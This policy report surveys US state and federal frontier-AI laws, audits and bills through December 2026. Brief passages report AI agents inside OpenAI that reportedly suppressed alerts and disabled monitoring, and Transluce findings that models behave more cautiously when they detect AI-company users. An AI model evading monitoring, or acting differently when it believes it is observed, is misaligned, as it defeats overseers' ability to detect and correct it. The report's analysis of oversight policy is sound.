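| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
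| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| Warning from an employee | Staff who manage these risks | Attorney general, a federal authority or the company | At any time |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

A framework has to cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards against them, the use of outside evaluators and the security of model weights. But the act sets no particular standard for any of them, as a later California Assembly analysis pointed out. A company could apparently satisfy the clause on outside evaluators by explaining that it doesn't use any.

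The act has some force because a large developer must comply with its own framework. This makes voluntary commitments legally binding, though the company can still rewrite them. If Anthropic's old promise to pause training had been part of its framework under SB 53, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026 by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious commitments out of the document the law requires. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also separate from its Preparedness Framework.

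The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation, or use a contract to prevent them from reporting one. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

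Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

### How the clauses spread

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, largely in the language of California's law (CalMatters, 2025). The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million.

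Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It repeats the ten framework subjects in California's SB 53 almost word for word. It also has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same computing and revenue thresholds, and the same ban on materially false statements about risk, with the same exception for good-faith statements. In both states, developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years.

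| Law | Main duty | Starts | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
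| California SB 813 | Sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI | Fast-tracked by an order of September 2026 | State agencies | Apparently none for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence | Fast-tracked by the same order | State agencies | Apparently none for developers |

Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. Failing to file or correct a statement costs $1,000 a day, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The fees are meant to cover administering the act, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported. The Illinois law therefore does better than California's on the second test of hardening. Connecticut has copied California's thresholds and whistleblower rules but not the rest of its law.

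All of these laws draw heavily on what companies were already doing. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that publishing frameworks had become an industry practice through the voluntary efforts of the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently. Under the act, developers can use a "system card", the safety document they usually publish with a new model, as the required report on that model.

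A company that kept its existing practices would therefore find compliance fairly easy, but it could no longer quietly drop them. However, the legislators left out the most demanding part of the 2024 Seoul commitments, the promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company could not keep within its own limits. That promise binds a developer in these states only if the developer chooses to include it in its framework.

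### The first year of SB 53

The Office of Emergency Services, better known for coordinating the response to earthquakes and wildfires, receives the reports through a secure portal at its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The public doesn't know how many have arrived, because the act exempts them from California's public records law and the first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027. The act gave the office no dedicated budget or staff for the work, but the office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who had worked on frontier AI policy at Oxford.

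California has apparently not collected any penalty under the act. The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Only the attorney general's office can bring such a dispute to court, so no court has ruled on OpenAI's interpretation.

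On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which he called one of 80 known incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither that report nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a claim under SB 53. OpenAI objected that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified.

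There are good reasons to rely on the older laws. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more than $1 million. SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A stolen or uncontrolled model counts only if somebody is injured or killed, or the harm reaches the catastrophic level. Without such harm, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

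The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report the attack. The agents that OpenAI described in October seem closer to meeting the definition. According to Bonta, they were working inside the company, not in a test, and could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but says California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Several of the report's thirteen authors have since changed jobs, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the state's 2025 expert group and now works at Anthropic.

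*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued that without a systematic way to check compliance, California would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would address all three gaps. The state would set safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and officials could limit the use of AI to design AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

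Officials could also order a company to stop running a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it, and officials would have to lift it when the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal would go further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to turn their models off, by letting the state order them to do so.

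None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Who will do the auditing

Illinois has the most detailed audit rules of the three states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois emergency agency and the attorney general also get only a redacted version.

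The audit checks whether a company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but doesn't directly assess whether its models are safe. If a company had fully followed a weak framework, the auditor would have to report compliance. The company also chooses its auditor, much as steamboat owners chose their inspectors after 1838. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them.

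Newsom's experts suggested that California license AI auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would stop companies from choosing the more lenient auditor, roughly as the 1852 act did for steamboats. The experts also want regulators to receive the audit findings unredacted.

A shortage of auditors could undermine even well-written rules. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, so auditors need access to staff more than to documents.

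The number of auditors needed depends greatly on the kind of audit. If eight developers each needed a yearly audit by 15 specialists working for two months, the work would take the equivalent of 20 full-time people, which a small industry could supply by 2028. If the same teams had to follow the companies all year, as California's proposal for testing at every stage might require, the industry would need 120 people, and AI companies would be competing to hire most of them.

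Even a well-staffed auditor that makes no mistakes could see a better-behaved model than customers get. The research group Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer reveals that they have identified the user.

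In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), then a policy researcher, proposed that the government license several private organizations to set standards for developers and certify them. Joining would be voluntary, but certified companies would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball argued that an ordinary regulator would probably adapt too slowly, whereas private bodies could try different standards and compete. He also preferred to regulate companies instead of individual models, because older computing thresholds had missed the first reasoning models.

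Competition among certifiers is also the plan's main weakness. Developers would prefer the least demanding certifier, so the government would have to be willing to cancel a lenient certifier's licence. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the public expertise that his plan is meant to make less necessary. The lawsuit protection is valuable too, and if California had already granted it, victims of a misused model might have had no claim against a certified developer. SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of this idea, with a legal defence for certified companies. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions only the independent audit system in its account of the signed law.

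### Attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate's version would have applied the moratorium through conditions on federal money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates their support for state regulation, because a compromise had collapsed the night before. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it. Still, the vote showed that Congress wouldn't override state laws without replacing them with something.

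That December, Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot itself override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

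According to WSGR Data Advisor, the federal government had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court by July 2026, but Illinois's law might be a more likely target because it requires audits. The obvious legal arguments against these laws are that they burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak. The Supreme Court weakened the first argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The summer's incidents also made it politically awkward to attack a law that mainly requires developers to report accidents.

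Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies that built or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review.

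Colorado legislators thus replaced the statute before it took effect. The lawsuit added pressure, but the act was in trouble well before then. Like the EU's high-risk duties, it would have affected many ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, who had reason to complain to their local representatives. SB 53 mainly affects a handful of companies, some of which wanted it or something like it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has backed the shared template as a route to a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The template has probably spread partly because its requirements are modest.

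### One national rule or several state ones

Complying with all three states' laws looks like a small burden so far. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, has a yearly audit and publishes one framework would meet most of the requirements, apart from separate filings and fees. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork," and the usual argument for a single rule is that developers should not have to follow fifty. The burden could grow if California passes its new recommendations and another large state adopts different ones.

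There are stronger reasons for a national rule. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so California's choices affect people in states that had no vote on them. Judging a model's military or biological dangers can require classified information that a state emergency office doesn't have. Newsom himself has called for robust national regulations. California also applies the same reasoning to its own cities and counties, because SB 53 overrides any rules they have adopted since January 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

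Supporters of state laws reply that waiting for Congress can mean waiting indefinitely, as it has for online privacy. They also argue that states can try different rules and learn from the results. This argument is less persuasive because the three laws are nearly identical, so comparing them shows little about which duties work, except on audits and reporting deadlines, where they differ. Still, Illinois can find out whether annual audits are practical before Congress has to decide whether to require them nationally.

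The content of the national rule therefore matters more than whether there is one. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, the missing verification would be harder to fix, because adding it would require a federal majority. The derivatives act of 2000 had a similar effect when it put an exemption into federal law and overrode the states. A federal law that set a minimum and let states exceed it would avoid that problem, though it would create some duplicate paperwork. SB 315 takes a third approach by letting a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, provided that it requires incident reports and independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

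## United States federal rules, June to December 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed is voluntary, and MeriTalk reports that it explicitly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

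### How the June order works

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a process with roughly four steps:

1. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and cybersecurity, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
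3. The government asks the developer of a covered model for access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get it early.

Since the test measures cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen might never be covered.

The Federation's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The government also hasn't published criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable to a company. The Federation would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres don't take developers' money, but they work for the agencies whose standards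 they would assess, so they would protect the process from the companies better than from the NSA.

OpenAI announced within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In early July the government was still negotiating release standards with the companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed basic open questions, including what counted as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

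The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

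### Whether review has become approval

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The public evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim.

What happened to Anthropic is the best evidence for their view. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the company halted access to two of its models because of restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. So the government can take a frontier model off the market, and it did so under a different law from the one people were arguing about. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill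 to US lawmakers* reports that the administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" review would presumably consider both events.

There is much less evidence that officials approve each release. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive", but he didn't say that OpenAI had needed permission. No public account describes a model that officials rejected under the framework, or a developer that went ahead without a review. We would see the same thing whether officials were informally licensing models or companies found the reviews useful, and there is no good way to tell which while the framework is secret.

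If the practice does amount to approval, it has drawbacks that an open licensing system would avoid. A company that gives in to a hint has no decision to challenge in court, as it usually would if it were refused a licence. The public can't see the standard either. Even China's regulator publishes a list of the chatbots that have completed its filing process.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

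The summer's incidents increased pressure for stricter rules. On 16 September ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further. The groups also predicted that voluntary commitments would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

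Thirteen days later Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the commitments of 2023, were not among them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

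1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

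The accord's layers of oversight closely resemble those that American law requires for company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. The act also created a public board to inspect the auditors and made it a crime, punishable by prison, for executives to knowingly certify false accounts, whereas the accord has no equivalent inspectors or penalties.

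The accord also sets no threshold for how dangerous a model has to be before a company must hold it back. Accountants can check a company's books against accounting rules that somebody else wrote, but the second and third layers only test whether the controls operate as the company intended, so an auditor could truthfully give a clean report on weak controls.

In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to oversee this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the accounting model well.

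Under the schedule the Force agreed with the companies on 3 December, the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, CNA reported, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who started in December would have no agreed standards to audit against until then. That isn't a serious problem if the auditor helps the company prepare, but auditors who help design controls are less independent when they judge them.

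The Force and the companies also discussed recent AI discoveries that might weaken encryption. They repeated the government's view, which outsiders cannot verify, that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". In the same week, according to Hashim and colleagues, the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards. Both statements can be right, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start before the danger arrives.

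Some enforcement could come from existing law. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC can demand documents without new legislation. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the FTC could treat the claim as deception, as it has done when companies broke their own privacy policies.

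This power has the same limits as it had for privacy, and the FTC has become less independent of the White House because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. A Senate bill would give the FTC a more definite job, enforcing disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### Four bills

Congress began with a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on 4 June. It would have put CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years, five times what the House Science Committee approved later that month, and overridden some state AI laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the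 draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it worse than nothing as written.

Its core became the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is very quick for Congress. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the breach the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

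Three more bills followed in November and early December, and Trahan reworked hers.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) had not agreed to the changes by 1 December | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Sen. Schiff (D) | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with the NSA and Defense Department |
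| Who tests | Independent auditors | Outside reviewers, within a federal evaluation system | Evaluations under the new regulator | NSA |
| Power to block | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, for a serious and immediate danger | Yes, no release without approval | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
| State laws | Overrides only weaker ones | Leaves states free to go further | Leaves stronger ones in force | No override reported |
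| Status | Introduced in July; summary of changes on 19 November | Discussion draft, early December | Announced in early December | Introduced 10 November |

None of the four could apply until Congress passed it and the regulator wrote rules to implement it. The most striking change since June is in the row on state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under Trahan's summary of 19 November, the federal requirements would instead be a minimum that states could exceed. She would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

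The American AI Security Act is the narrowest of the four. A developer would give the NSA access to a model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it or after substantially changing it. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model.

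Drug companies had the same right under the 1938 act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar clause in another proposal, because a review with a deadline like this restrains developers only to the extent that the tester can finish in time. If the NSA had two teams and each review took 45 days, it could finish about 16 reviews a year. If six developers each submitted a new or substantially changed model every three months, the NSA would receive 24 a year, and about a third would be released without a complete review. The NSA might gain time by declaring submissions incomplete, as the FDA's reviewers did, but companies with this much money at stake would probably sue.

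The sponsors disagree about who should do the testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. The case for government testing is persuasive for dangers that involve classified knowledge, but checking whether a company follows its own procedures depends much less on clearances and more on time spent inside the company.

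A fifth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about $178 million a day, so it could afford the penalty for a while, though the harm to its reputation would probably deter it. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach at Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have applied to the event that prompted it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

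Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. It would let the government stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would expressly forbid any other department or official to suspend a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also quotes Bullock, who thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but said this might be because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse emergency powers. That concern has a basis in experience, since Anthropic had already lost access to its own models for nearly three weeks.

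The October draft would also have overridden some state laws. By 30 November, after an election, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### What it takes to pass one

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure combines two issues, so it may include voters who were angry about electricity bills but did not necessarily want model evaluations.

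The Democratic majorities are large but not large enough to pass a law alone. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but they have to be about taxes and spending. Democrats could perhaps fund a testing centre that way, though not a licensing system, and Trump could still veto the bill.

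Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who suggests that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. But that framework covers protecting children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, so Democrats would have to add the president's priorities to a safety bill, and Daniels doubts that their voters would be easily persuaded to support this. The accord may be a better basis for legislation. Trump and the other signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps", so it would be somewhat awkward for him to veto a bill that did only that.

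The other route is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass. House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill. Of the four AI bills, Gottheimer's would fit most naturally there, because it gives the work to the NSA. The president can still veto the bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

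The timing gives the parties opposite incentives. This Congress ends on 3 January, and before the election Democrats feared that Republicans would use its last weeks to pass a bill of their choosing. One candidate was a Senate draft from negotiators led by John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It combined a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats can now expect better terms if they wait. One Democrat, Representative Ted Lieu, still wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the session ends. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also backed a kill switch.

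Disputes among Democrats over committee jurisdiction may slow AI bills after January. The American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, and the bill on CAISI to Science. A single committee on AI would simplify this, and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled one out. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, but caucuses can't send bills to the floor.

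### The case against acting now

Opponents argue that legislators would be writing rules before anyone knows how to measure what matters. That objection is stronger against a statute full of technical thresholds than against these bills, which mostly tell a regulator to write the details and revise them. Bullock considers the rulemaking powers in the FRONTIER Act very strong. But powers that let a regulator keep up with the technology could also let an administration act against a company it disliked. Congress would also have to grant such powers explicitly, because since 2024 courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Short emergency orders with quick court review, as California's governor has proposed, seem better than either unchecked power or none.

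The worry that regulation protects incumbents applies to some of these measures more than others. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would rarely affect a start-up. Licensing under the MONITOR Act could favor incumbents more, because a newcomer would need approval from officials who already knew its larger rivals well. The accord also has a similar problem, since its six signatories will meet to write the industry's standards themselves.

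Trump's main argument is that strict rules would let China catch up. But a review delays a model only if it can't take place alongside the developer's own final tests, and Chinese chatbot developers also wait while officials test their models. Amodei replies that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead, giving companies time to be careful. That depends on the government restricting chips. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues.

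Other critics think the bills are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts thought Amodei's proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, even though they include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days. The gap suggests that a company will accept a much longer wait when its rivals have to accept it too, or perhaps that a long wait is easier to propose than to carry out.

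### The accord against the four tests

The accord still fails the first test, since Trump or any of the companies could abandon it without asking Congress. But one layer is about to become law through the yearly audits that Illinois will require. California would also hold a company to the other layers if the company wrote them into its safety framework.

The companies will pay for the teams and auditors, but the Super Intelligence Force apparently still has no appropriation. It also has no power to demand anything. Each auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and if the committee ignores the report, the accord gives no official a right to see it. The FTC could obtain the report during an investigation, and the June suspension showed that the government can stop a model, but neither power comes from the accord.

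No one yet knows whether the accord will last, and the December deadline won't reveal much, because hiring an auditor costs these companies very little. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. If one of the six withdrew, the other five would have to decide whether to keep delaying their releases for controls that a competitor no longer had.

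## How much changes while a rule is being made

Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in July 2026, but developers won't need an independent audit under it until January 2028. They will keep building models during those 18 months, so the first auditors will examine systems that legislators never saw. A simple formula estimates how far AI moves in the meantime:

growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

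If some measure of AI doubles every six months, it doubles three times in 18 months and grows eightfold. Choosing the measure and estimating its doubling time are harder than this calculation.

### Capability

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes means that it should finish about half of the tasks that take a person three and a half hours, not that it can work unattended for that long.

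METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, calculated that models' time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Two later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, one from Anthropic and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, which used the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time.

| Delay between signature and start | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
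|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (California's SB 53) | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 12 months (New York's RAISE Act) | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months (audits in Illinois) | 7 times | 23 times | 71 times |

A federal law such as the SAFE AI Act would belong in the bottom row if Congress gave companies as long to prepare as Illinois did. Four months is probably the most sensible of the three doubling times, because the 196-day figure includes the slower years before 2024 and the 89-day figure predates a March 2026 correction that cut METR's values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

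We can also check the past without extrapolating. EU member states first wrote general-purpose AI into the draft AI Act in December 2022, and the duties on such models began to apply in August 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 came out the month the duties began, with a horizon about 60 times as long, or about 50 times if the correction took off the full 20 percent.

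Newer estimates are much less precise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set contains few tasks that long, so a handful of lucky successes can move the estimate by many hours. And if a model passes nearly every task, its success curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of task lengths tested. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra. As of December 2026, we can't tell from this measure whether the four-month pace has continued.

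The formula also assumes a constant pace. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that AI systems might be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, which could make progress two to twenty times as fast. He concludes that rules meant to slow this must be in place within nine months, and preferably within three to six. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through an 18-month delay, the growth factor would be 108 instead of 23. If it rose to eight months, the factor would be about 10. Wiblin's date is a forecast by someone campaigning for quick action, but a legislature can't safely assume the lower factor either.

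A horizon 23 times as long would make some rules more outdated than others. A duty to report accidents would work about as well in 2028 as in 2026, provided the developer noticed the accident, but a fixed list of test questions could be useless by then.
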